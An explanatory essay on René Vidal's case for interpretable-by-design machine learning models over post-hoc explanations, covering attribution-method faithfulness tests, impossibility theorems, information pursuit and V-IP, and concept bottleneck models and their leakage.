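# René Vidal's case for interpretable-by-design models over post-hoc explanations

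## Vidal's position and the case against post-hoc explanations

René Vidal is a computer vision and machine learning researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, where he holds a chair in engineering and radiology and directs the Institute for Data Engineering and Science. He and a group of coauthors, many of them colleagues from his earlier years at Johns Hopkins University, argue against the common practice of training an accurate but opaque model first and then looking for an explanation of its decisions. They think these explanations often fail to show how the model decides, and that a model should instead predict only from facts its user can read.

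*Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum et al., 2022), which Vidal co-wrote with four others, sets out the position at length. Vidal (2023) presented it to a wider audience in the *Shutterstock Distinguished Lecture* at Stony Brook University, and again that year in Munich and in Waterloo, Ontario, under the title *Explainable AI via Semantic Information Pursuit*. Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal (2025) turned the material into a tutorial, *Foundations of Interpretable AI*, which they taught at CVPR and ICCV, two of the main computer vision conferences. The most recent restatement is in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026).

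The tutorial opens with the example of a model that predicts from a brain scan, with 98.6% probability, that a patient has Alzheimer's disease. A doctor will want a reason, such as atrophy in a particular region. If the model is a *black box*, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to prediction, someone has to run a separate procedure on the finished model to get a reason. The result is a *post-hoc explanation*. The most common procedures are *attribution methods*, which score how much each input feature mattered to the prediction. For images, the features are usually pixels, and the scores form a heat map, or *saliency map*.

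An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its prediction. If the map colours the shrunken region but the model relied on a mark that the scanner left in a corner of the image, the map is unfaithful, even though it looks medically sensible. An explanation is *correct* if its statements about the input are true. A faithful explanation can be incorrect, as when the model bases its prediction on atrophy that it has wrongly detected. A model is *interpretable by design* if it computes the prediction from the explanation itself. Such a model would first determine whether there is atrophy in this region, answer a few similar questions, and then predict from the answers alone.

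### The argument in five premises

The case runs through the papers and talks in slightly different words. Its premises are these:

1. Attribution methods give little guarantee of faithfulness.
2. Scores on pixels are not in the user's vocabulary.
3. A good explanation depends on the task, consists of elementary units, and is concise and sufficient.
4. A model that predicts only from such an explanation is faithful by construction.
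5. Developers should therefore build models that way, at least where decisions are risky.

On faithfulness, Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that users have no assurance that an attribution is right, though they do not say that every attribution is wrong. Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal explain in the ICCV version of the tutorial that nobody has a ground truth against which to measure a post-hoc explanation. If people knew how the model had reached its decision, they would not need the explanation.

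The account of a good explanation draws on ordinary cases. Someone may explain that a picture shows a car because there are wheels, a windshield and doors. A physician may explain that a patient's chest pain is probably not a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) because the level of D-dimer, a clotting marker, is low. Both explanations combine a few simple units, though the vocabulary depends on the task and the listener. An explanation is *sufficient* if it includes every variable that affects the prediction. Chattopadhyay and colleagues present these properties as intuitively desirable, without deriving them from more basic principles. Vidal ends his part of the CVPR tutorial by listing the definition and evaluation of interpretability as open questions.

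A model of this kind is faithful almost by definition, since nothing outside the explanation enters the prediction. The restriction to risky decisions reflects the 2022 paper, in which Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that explanations in domain-specific terms can be crucial for adopting machine learning in risky fields such as healthcare. Vidal repeats the point in the 2023 lectures. The argument therefore depends largely on the first two premises, because if attributions were reliable and readable, a hospital could keep its most accurate black box and explain it afterwards.

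### How attribution methods compute their scores

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient. For an image that a network has labelled "junco", a small bird, the map shows how fast the "junco" score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and pixels with a large derivative count as important. Raw gradients look noisy, so researchers have devised many variants that give cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer, where the network represents larger patches of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the actual image, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two.

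LIME needs no access to the model's internals. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes how LIME generates variations of the input, records the black box's output on each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, that matches those outputs near the original input. The simple model's coefficients serve as the scores. They depend on which variations LIME happens to sample, and the tutorial lists this instability among the method's drawbacks.

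SHAP builds on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. In words, it is the average amount that the feature adds, over all orders in which the features could arrive. Take a model with two features whose output is 0 with neither, 4 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 10 with both. Feature A adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so it scores 6. B adds 2 or 6 and scores 4. The two scores sum to the full output of 10.

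The formula doesn't define what it means for a feature to be absent. One option, which Jeremias Sulam covers in the CVPR tutorial, is to replace missing features with a fixed reference value. This takes little compute, but the resulting patchwork images don't resemble the real data. The alternative is to average over realistic values of the missing features given the ones that remain, which requires a good model of the data.

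### Tests of faithfulness

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that, at a minimum, a map that explains what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network for classifying photographs, with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output. After each step they recomputed the saliency maps and measured their similarity to the originals. They repeated the test on smaller networks for images of handwritten digits and clothing. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training set but only chance performance on new images. They then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

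Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird stayed visible long after the upper layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

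This is strong evidence against judging a map by its looks, and against guided backpropagation in particular, but weaker evidence against post-hoc explanations as a family. In his slides, Vidal names LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP as the main trend, then cites the 2018 study to argue that such explanations are unfaithful. But Grad-CAM passed the study's tests, and LIME and SHAP weren't tested. Adebayo and colleagues hoped for more rigorous evaluation of new methods and said they were not passing judgment on existing ones.

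Even a clear failure on the weight test may reflect the test images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on specially built tasks in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these tasks.

A harder test requires some knowledge of what the model ignores. To get it, Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 1,000 images for each of 100 combinations. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object classifier's accuracy fell to chance, while the scene classifier lost no accuracy. An attribution method should therefore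 give the objects much more weight in the first classifier than in the second.

In one experiment, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until its presence left the network's output almost unchanged, though a person could still see it plainly. In over 80% of examples, most of the methods they tested still gave the dog's region much higher scores than the same region without the dog. The exceptions were, again, Grad-CAM and plain gradients. The result is weaker because Yang and Kim counted only positive scores, and a dog whose pixels push the output up and down by equal amounts would have no net effect but would still play a part in the computation. Still, a user who saw the dog highlighted would wrongly conclude that it had mattered to the outcome.

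Slack and colleagues raise a different worry, that a developer can rig a racially discriminatory classifier so that LIME and SHAP give innocuous explanations of it. This matters to a regulator auditing a hostile company, but it does not show how often the two methods mislead about models that nobody has rigged.

### A theorem about SHAP and Integrated Gradients

The most general result comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which appeared after Vidal first stated his position and which the 2026 paper cites. It concerns users who want to know what a model would do if a feature changed. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, or a radiologist may ask whether the prediction depends on a watermark on the X-ray.

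Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input being explained and the model's average output on a baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature's score depends only on its own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which their users often consider an advantage.

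Suppose, for example, that a loan score depends only on income. The score is 0 at the baseline income, rises to 3 as income increases, and has fallen back to 2 at the applicant's income. Completeness requires the attribution to be +2, the total change from the baseline. But the applicant wants to know how the score would change if their income rose, and will read +2 as a sign that more income helps, although the score is falling at that point.

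Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the trouble is general. Choose any behaviour of the model near the input and any value of the attribution. If the class of models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, as neural networks are, some model has both, because the function can bend as needed outside the neighbourhood. Any test that relies on the attribution alone then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

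Sensitivity is the worst-case rate at which the test detects the behaviour, and specificity is the rate at which it correctly indicates the behaviour's absence. No such test is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip, which scores one half on each.

Because worst cases may be rare in practice, the team also ran experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, computed attributions on 20 test examples per network, and compared the attributions with how the output changed when they varied the features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing when used to predict which direction of change would raise the output and whether a feature mattered. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images, where the team scored individual pixels.

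This study supports Vidal's premise more than the others do because it covers SHAP, which the weight test did not. However, its theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM or LIME, and plain gradients reliably answer the question for very small changes. The team also concludes that users who specify exactly what they want to know can often find out by running the model many times with the feature altered, which is itself a post-hoc procedure.

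### Newer attribution methods

Later methods generally pass the weight test. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), coauthored by Sulam, reports that all the methods it compares degrade completely once every weight in a small network is random. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) finds the same kind of sensitivity for a method called WAM on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) finds it for saliency maps from HiT, a transformer-based image classifier, though one of the two similarity measures drops less than the other. In each case the designers tested their own method. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, which is necessary for faithfulness but far from sufficient.

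*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a further theorem, that no ranking of features, however well engineered, can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) when features are strongly correlated. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the proof. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run an equally good model that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model will reverse the two features between models, unless it leaves them unordered, and a ranking that keeps them in the same order must misdescribe one of the models. Neighbouring pixels are correlated in this way. The theorem does allow a ranking to be faithful to one particular model, so it bears more on Nguyen and colleagues' complaint that post-hoc methods lack stability than on their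 complaint about faithfulness.

The premise therefore holds as stated in the 2022 paper, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that attributions are generally unfaithful. Some attribution methods respond to the model and some work well for narrow questions, but none of the tests gives a doctor reason to trust the map of a particular scan.

### Pixels and the user's vocabulary

Even a perfectly faithful saliency map may be ambiguous. Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal show a map for the prediction "brushing teeth", with a bright patch near the mouth. The patch covers both the mouth and the toothbrush, so the user cannot tell which of the two mattered. A question such as "does the bird have a yellow belly?" has no such ambiguity, because anyone can check the answer against the photograph.

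The example is convincing for photographs, but the objection does not apply to all post-hoc explanations. In a table of loan applications, the features are income and credit history, which are terms users already use. Post-hoc methods also don't have to work on raw features. TCAV, which the tutorial also teaches, takes a set of pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set that do not, and finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them. It then measures how strongly a shift in that direction affects the prediction "zebra". The result is a score for stripes, computed on a black-box model that has already been trained. Yang and Kim included TCAV in their comparison of the object and scene classifiers, and it showed the sharpest contrast of any method.

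TCAV requires someone to think of the relevant concepts and collect example images. The ICCV slides list much the same requirement as a drawback of concept-based models that are interpretable by design. A model can also have a built-in explanation without a readable vocabulary. Chattopadhyay and colleagues discuss a decision tree for bird species that learns its own branching questions from data. Its structure can be inspected, but the pictures on either side of the first branch give no hint of what the question is. Readable vocabulary and built-in explanation are thus separate properties, and Vidal's programme needs both. TCAV cannot guarantee that the prediction depended only on the named concepts.

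### Defences of post-hoc explanation

Vidal grants the main practical advantage of post-hoc explanations, which is that they require no retraining and leave the model's accuracy unchanged. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, add that most companies lack the staff to design custom interpretable models and rely on general-purpose networks trained by others. Realistically, these companies may have to choose between a post-hoc explanation and none.

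Another reply is that attribution scores can be given statistical guarantees. Sulam, who teaches the tutorials with Vidal, works on Shapley-value methods with such guarantees, and Vidal's list of open questions includes hypothesis tests of a feature's importance as one possible meaning of interpretability. Such a test would give a known error rate for the claim that a feature matters. The user would still not learn how the model combined the features, but the test would partly answer the objection that attributions come with no guarantee.

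Madsen and colleagues reject the choice between post-hoc explanations and interpretable-by-design models. They agree that researchers have proposed and then debunked one post-hoc method after another. But they make a similar criticism of models with built-in explanations, because researchers can often inspect only one part of the network, and that part takes its input from black-box components. Their standard example is attention weights, which many researchers once took to show which words a language model relied on. Earlier layers may already have mixed information from different words before the weights are applied. The same problem may arise in any system in which a neural network supplies the readable facts.

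Their alternatives keep the general-purpose model but change its training. One is to train the model so that a given explanation method becomes faithful to it, though Madsen and colleagues warn that a network that learns to produce explanations may encode the prediction in them. Another is to make faithfulness measurable. Deleting a truly important word should change the prediction, but ordinary models behave erratically when words are missing, which makes the measurement unreliable. A model trained on such inputs gives a meaningful answer, and one can then search for the explanation that scores best. Madsen and colleagues report that this works with standard language models such as RoBERTa.

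Nick Oh (2024), in *Position: In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, questions the standard itself. Human experts also decide first and explain later, and studies find that what they attend to often differs from the reasons they report. People still trust experts because of their track record. Oh argues by analogy that an approximate explanation of a model can yield knowledge if its users state its limits and test what they infer from it against real-world evidence. Citing Bilodeau and colleagues, Oh excludes methods that perform no better than random attribution, and defends post-hoc explanations only for models used in scientific research.

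With those restrictions, Oh and Vidal disagree less than their titles suggest. A biologist who gets a misleading hint about a gene loses some weeks in the laboratory, but the experiment exposes the error. A doctor with one patient's scan usually can't run a comparable experiment before acting, and Vidal wants the explanation built into the model for decisions of that sort.

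## Information pursuit and its guarantee of faithfulness

Vidal and his coauthors use information pursuit (IP) to build the explanation into the model. On the project page *Information Pursuit*, Chattopadhyay compares the method to the game twenty questions. The model selects a question about the input, uses the answer to choose the next question, and predicts the label once it has enough information. The prediction is based only on the answers, and the list of questions and answers serves as the explanation.

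Each question is a *query*, and its meaning must be clear to the user. Before training, domain experts (or, in later work, a language model) draw up the *query set*, which contains every query the model may ask for the task. A query might be whether a bird has a yellow belly, or whether the word "visit" appears in a news headline. The queries that the model asks about one input, together with their answers, form the *query-answer chain*.

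The query set as a whole should be *sufficient*. Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave this a precise meaning in 2022. Let X be the input, Y the label and Q the query set. Then Q is sufficient if, for every input x and label y,

p(y | x) = p(y | the answers of x to all queries in Q).

In other words, if two photographs have the same answers to every query, every label must be equally probable for both. A query set without colour would fail for birds, because it could not distinguish species that differ only in plumage colour. The definition concerns the label, not what a particular model does with the input.

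Asking every query would give a sufficient explanation, but nobody wants to read 312 answers about one bird. The aim is therefore to find the strategy π that

minimises E[number of queries that π asks about X]
subject to E[d(p(Y | X), p(Y | chain))] ≤ ε.

Here d measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and ε is a tolerance the developer sets. The constraint requires the chain to predict the label nearly as well as the whole input. A strategy is a rule that takes the current chain and returns either another query or the decision to stop.

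### Choosing the next query

Finding the best strategy is NP-complete, and in practice intractable for all but small query sets. IP instead chooses, at each step, the query whose answer is expected to be most informative about the label, without planning further ahead. Geman and Jedynak introduced the algorithm in *An Active Testing Model for Tracking Roads in Satellite Images* (1996). They traced roads by testing for short road segments one at a time, choosing each test to remove as much uncertainty as possible about where the road ran. Donald Geman is also a coauthor of the 2022 paper.

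The measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H and counted in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. The *mutual information* between an answer and the label is the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce the label's entropy:

I(q(X); Y | chain so far) = H(Y | chain so far) − H(Y | chain so far, q(X)).

The first term on the right is the same for every query, so the most informative query is the one that leaves the least uncertainty, as *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

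Suppose that a picture shows a bison, a tiger, an eagle or a penguin, each equally likely. The entropy is 2 bits. The query "Has fur?" splits the animals into two pairs, so 1 bit remains whatever the answer, and the query yields 1 bit. The query "Has horns?" singles out the bison. A quarter of the time the answer is yes and no uncertainty remains, but otherwise three animals are left, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The expected remainder is 1.19 bits, so this query yields only 0.81 bits.

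IP therefore starts with the fur query. If the answer is yes, "has horns?" now provides a full bit of information and distinguishes a bison from a tiger. If the answer is no, "has horns?" provides no information, and IP would select a query such as "can it fly?" instead. This strategy identifies every animal in two queries. Starting with horns would identify a bison in one query but take 2.25 queries on average.

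IP stops when no remaining query is expected to yield more than ε bits. If the input practically determines the label, IP can instead stop when the probability of one label reaches 1 − ε. In the 2022 version, either condition must hold for several steps in a row, which helps because the greedy rule evaluates only the next query. If the label depends on whether two answers match, neither answer is informative by itself, so the rule gives no reason to choose either query. Once one is answered, the other becomes informative.

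Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that IP needs, on average, at most one more query than the best strategy if the query set contains every yes-or-no question whose answer the label determines. Readable query sets contain a tiny fraction of these questions. The 2022 paper left guarantees for realistic query sets as an open problem. *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization* (Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues, 2024) takes up this problem for yes-or-no tests.

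### A bird in nine queries

The main example in the 2022 paper uses CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with 312 yes-or-no attributes. For a photograph of a great crested flycatcher, IP's first five queries established that the bird had a perching shape, an all-purpose beak and a yellow belly, but no yellow throat or yellow upperparts. Only four species were still likely. The sixth query eliminated the green jay and Scott's oriole, which have black breasts. The seventh separated the flycatcher, which has a buff back, from the tropical kingbird, whose back is greyish. After nine queries, the model gave the correct species a probability of 99%.

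The model used an average of 14.7 queries per bird and identified the correct species in 76.7% of the test photographs. Using all 312 answers raised its accuracy only to 76.8%.

Some chains are long, though. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also sorted news headlines, each with a brief description, into ten topics by asking which of 1,000 words appeared. A typical item contains fewer than nine of these words, so most answers are no, and IP needed about 199 queries on average. In their example, a yes to "eat" first pointed towards food and wellness. Later answers, including a yes to "visit" and to "york", moved the model to travel, and it stopped after 125 queries. The paper's figure shows only the 20 answers that changed the probabilities most, which keeps it readable but leaves out part of the explanation.

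### From a generative model to V-IP

To compute mutual information, IP needs to know how likely each answer is, given the label and the answers so far. An ordinary decision tree estimates this by counting the training examples that share those answers. After a dozen queries there are hardly any left to count. The 2022 version therefore learns a generative model of labels and answers together. This is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the answers for each input into a short hidden vector z and learns to reconstruct them from z and the label. It assumes that

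p(answers, z, y) = p(y) · p(z) · ∏ p(q(x) | z, y),

where the product runs over all queries in Q. That is, once the label and z are known, one answer gives no further information about another. Earlier implementations assumed this for the label alone, which is rarely realistic. Lighting and camera position, for example, affect many answers about a photograph at once, and z can represent such common causes.

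At each step, the algorithm draws many values of z that fit the answers so far. It uses these to estimate the probability of every possible answer under every label, then calculates the mutual information for each query and asks the query with the highest mutual information.

This is very slow. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one step takes about 47 seconds, and a run through the test images takes weeks. Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, observed that IP only has to know which query is best, not how many bits it is worth. Their version, variational information pursuit (V-IP), trains one network, the *querier*, to pick the next query from the chain so far. A second network, the *classifier*, takes the chain with the new answer added and gives a probability for each label. If S is the chain so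 far and q the query that the querier picks, the training objective is to

minimise E[ D_KL( p(Y | X) ‖ p̂(Y | S, q(X)) ) ],

where p̂ is the classifier's output. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far this output falls short of what one could predict from the whole input. The querier thus learns to pick queries whose answers improve the prediction most.

The 2023 paper proves that the optimal querier for this objective follows the IP strategy exactly. The argument depends on the fact that, given the chain so far, the input holds a fixed amount of further information about the label. A new answer reveals some of it and leaves the rest:

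I(X; Y | S) = I(q(X); Y | S) + I(X; Y | q(X), S).

Since the left side does not depend on q, minimising what remains is the same as maximising what the answer reveals.

Training starts with chains of randomly chosen queries, then uses chains that the current querier produces, because these resemble the ones that will occur in practice. After training, choosing a query takes a single pass through the network. On the same MNIST task this took 0.11 seconds, roughly 400 times faster than the generative version. The proof covers the ideal querier and classifier, which trained networks only approximate. For a given number of queries, V-IP was slightly less accurate than the generative version on birds and headlines, and more accurate on images of Japanese characters.

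The gain in speed made larger tasks practical, including a synthetic medical dataset with 200 diseases and 328 symptoms. In one case, the patient reported itchy skin. V-IP's queries covered various skin conditions and, at the eleventh query, painful urination. The patient's positive answer left two likely diagnoses, balanitis and genital herpes. Further answers ruled out typical symptoms of balanitis, and V-IP correctly predicted herpes with 80% confidence.

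### What the guarantee covers

Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the prediction "solely a function" of the query-answer pairs. This follows from the model's structure, because the classifier receives only those pairs and the querier chooses each query using only the earlier answers. Two photographs with the same answers get the same queries and the same prediction, however different they look. Snow in the background cannot affect the prediction unless it changes an answer. This would be true even if both networks were badly trained, though the predictions would be poor.

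The restriction on the querier matters as much as the one on the classifier. Suppose the querier had access to the image and learned to ask "has horns?" only about penguins. The chain would correctly state that the animal has no horns, which is nearly useless for identifying it. But the classifier could learn to predict "penguin" whenever this question was asked, and the reader would not know that the choice of question had revealed the answer.

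The classifier in V-IP is a neural network, and the guarantee does not make its reasoning readable. The user can see that "yellow belly: yes" raised the probability of a flycatcher, but not how the network weighed that answer against the others. The user does know every answer the network received, and can change one to see how that affects the prediction.

### Where the answers come from

In the medical example, the answers are symptoms recorded in the data, and for headlines a program can look up the words, so the guarantee covers the whole path from input to prediction. With photographs and scans, however, a neural network usually has to supply the answers. It processes the entire image, and people cannot follow how it determines that a belly is yellow. The prediction then relies on answers from a black box, which is the problem Madsen and colleagues raised. Still, a user can check the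 color of a belly against the photograph much more easily than the name of a species.

The answers in the bird experiment have another problem. Because the human annotations were noisy, Chattopadhyay and colleagues followed earlier work and set the attributes by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the photographs of a species showed black wings, every photograph of that species was labelled as showing black wings. They trained a network on these labels and used it to answer the queries. When a bird faces away from the camera, the answer counted as correct for its belly is whatever holds for most of its species. A network could do well on such labels by recognising the species first and then listing its usual attributes, and the reported accuracies can't rule this out. If it did, the chain would present answers as evidence for the species when the network had derived them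 from its own guess at the species.

Wrong answers can also cause wrong diagnoses. Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis*, describe an ultrasound image of a malignant tumour that V-IP classified as benign. V-IP's first query was informative, and the answer was correct. The answering network was highly uncertain about the next two queries and got both wrong. V-IP could not detect this because it treats every answer as correct. The network will return a yes or no about abnormal lymph nodes even when the scan doesn't show the lymph nodes.

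Wrong answers can lower accuracy substantially. On a set of knee X-rays, V-IP reached 53% accuracy when it used all ten answers. When the team removed the wrong answers, which requires already knowing the right ones, accuracy rose to 72%.

Such an explanation is faithful but incorrect. It is still better than an unfaithful one, because a radiologist who reads it may spot the false statement and discard the diagnosis, though this requires checking the answers against the scan.

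Nahiduzzaman and colleagues propose estimating how uncertain the network is about each answer and giving these estimates to the querier, which learns to prefer reliable queries. Across five medical datasets, their best version was about 5% more accurate than V-IP on average and used 20% fewer queries. But the estimates come from the image and cover every query, including unasked ones. The choice of query therefore no longer depends only on earlier answers and can pass information about the image to the classifier, as in the penguin example, so the method loses part of the guarantee.

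### The comparison with Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP

In the 2022 paper, Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared IP with post-hoc explanations on black-and-white images of digits (MNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each query reveals a patch of 3×3 pixels. For every image, they counted the patches IP had queried, then selected the same number of patches with the highest average scores in attribution maps of a separately trained black box. The maps came from Integrated Gradients and from DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. They used a generative model of pixels and labels to predict the label from each selection of patches.

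| Patches chosen by | MNIST | KMNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information pursuit | 96.78% | 91.02% | 85.60% |
| Integrated Gradients | 78.48% | 84.87% | 78.49% |
| DeepSHAP | 87.98% | 88.90% | 88.36% |

IP won clearly on digits and narrowly on Japanese characters, but lost to DeepSHAP on clothing. The paper introduces the comparison as evidence that IP's explanations are more faithful to the underlying model than those of attribution methods. But the test measures sufficiency, or how well a few patches predict the label, and IP selects its patches for that purpose. IP also determines how many patches each method gets, and its scores in the table are the same as the accuracies the paper reports for IP's own predictions.

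This test doesn't measure faithfulness to the black box. If the black box relied on a stray mark in the corner of the image, a faithful map would highlight that corner and do badly, while a map made without using the black box would do well if it highlighted the most informative strokes of the digit. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly argues that, when a language model writes out its reasoning before an answer, sufficiency shows only that the relevant information is present, not that the model relies on it.

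The case for IP's faithfulness therefore has to rest on its structure. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that people who want to predict the label from a few patches will often do better with IP than with the highest-scoring patches in an attribution map.

### Whether a chain helps its reader

Chattopadhyay and colleagues write in the 2023 paper that letting users define the query set guarantees explanations that are interpretable and useful to them. The claim about interpretability is plausible, at least for individual queries, since users can leave out any they don't understand. Usefulness has to be tested, and the paper reports no user study. It evaluates V-IP by accuracy, speed and the number of queries.

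The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of simplicity. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues varied the patch size on MNIST, IP needed an average of 21.1 queries with single pixels and only 4.6 with 4×4 patches. But the 4×4 patches revealed 54.7 pixels per image, compared with the 21.1 revealed with single pixels. They chose 3×3 patches as a compromise because they judged that single pixels mean little to people and large patches contain too many features at once.

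In the 2025 tutorial by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, Vidal lists as an open question whether to define interpretability as the smallest set of interpretable features that suffices for prediction. This is essentially IP's objective, so IP would count as interpretable under that definition even if no one had read one of its chains. For evaluation, he suggests human studies, benchmarks, and testing whether people can predict the class from the explanation.

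If birdwatchers could name the flycatcher from its nine answers, that would show the chain makes sense to people who know birds. But a hospital would want to know whether the chain helps doctors notice when the model is wrong. Researchers could test this by giving doctors cases like the misread ultrasound, with and without the chain, and counting how often they catch the error.

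## How information pursuit compares with concept bottleneck models

The best-known alternative to information pursuit is the *concept bottleneck model* (CBM), which first predicts a set of human-named concepts and then predicts the label from them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea with a simple method for turning any neural network into a CBM. In *Bootstrapping Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Vision Models*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal (2024) say that CBMs inspired their use of concepts as queries.

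One of Koh and colleagues' two tasks is to grade knee osteoarthritis on X-rays. Radiologists had annotated each X-ray with ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Koh and colleagues take an ordinary image network and resize one layer to ten units, one per concept. The part of the network up to that layer, g, turns the image x into ten concept scores. A second part, f, turns the scores into a grade:

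ŷ = f(g(x)).

Since f receives only the scores, a CBM also computes its prediction from its explanation. The developer can train g and f separately, or train them together to

minimise (error on the label) + λ · (error on the concepts).

A small λ lets the network distort the concepts to improve its predictions. On the X-rays, CBMs were about as accurate as an ordinary network. On the CUB bird images, the jointly trained CBM misidentified the species in 19.9% of images, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and 24.0% for a CBM whose parts were trained separately.

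The main attraction is that users can correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can change that score and f will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the dataset's annotations, without radiologists. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. The benefit depends on the training. When λ was very small, inserting the true concept values made the grades slightly worse, because the scores no longer measured the concepts they were named after.

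A user can also correct an answer in information pursuit (IP), and the model then chooses its next queries based on the correction. A CBM scores every concept and combines the scores at once, while IP asks a few queries in an order that depends on the input. With a CBM, someone has to decide which scores to check. Koh and colleagues corrected the bird concepts in random order and needed several corrections before accuracy rose much. They suggest that future work could choose concepts by expected information gain, which is the rule IP uses.

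### Vidal's three objections

In his part of the 2025 tutorial by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, Vidal argues that concept bottleneck models (CBMs) are not enough. He describes a CBM whose last step is linear: it multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results. Such a model cannot express every relation between concepts and labels. For example, no pair of weights can capture a label that applies when two concepts are both present or both absent, but not when only one is present.

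But the last step of a CBM doesn't have to be linear. Koh and colleagues used a linear step for birds and a small non-linear network for X-rays, where switching to a linear step made corrections less effective. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reply that a non-linear last step is itself a black box, but so is the classifier in V-IP, the version of IP that trains a network to choose the queries. V-IP's user can at least watch the probabilities change with each answer. This advantage comes from training the classifier on partial sets of answers, and a developer could train the last step of a CBM in the same way.

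Vidal also objects that weights are a poor explanation for people who are not AI experts. This seems right for a long list of coefficients, though neither the tutorial nor the 2024 paper tests it on users. Koh and colleagues also offer an explanation without weights. A doctor can change one score and learn that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had not rated the joint space as too narrow. IP's chains are easy to read only when they are short.

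His last objection is that a CBM gives the same explanation for every input in a class. This is true of the weights, which are fixed for each class. But the 2024 paper, which Vidal coauthored, describes a CBM's explanation as each concept's value times its weight, and this product varies with the input. If "yellow belly" has a weight of 2 for flycatchers, it adds 1.8 to the flycatcher score of a photograph where the concept's value is 0.9, and 0.2 where the value is 0.1.

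On CUB, both designs have a problem of this kind. Koh and colleagues introduced the majority vote that gives all birds of a species the same attributes, and the IP experiments adopted it. If a network reproduced these labels perfectly, IP would produce the same chain of queries and answers for every bird of a species.

The three objections therefore apply only to CBMs that have a linear last step and explain their predictions with weights alone. The remaining difference is in presentation, since IP selects a few relevant facts for each input, while a standard CBM leaves that selection to the reader.

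### Leakage

*Leakage* is a more serious problem for CBMs than the three Vidal lists. A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and it can carry information that the concept's name does not suggest.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a CBM trained to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Neither the training nor the test images included any 4s or 5s, so the true answer to both questions was always no. The model should therefore have done no better than chance, or 50%, but it reached 69% accuracy.

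The reason is that a score also reflects how closely an image resembles a 4. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and the last step can learn to use such differences. It did so even though Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept network first, without showing it which digits were odd. A user would conclude that the prediction depended on whether the image showed a 4 or a 5, when none of the images showed either digit. The prediction comes from the scores alone, but their names don't accurately describe the information they contain.

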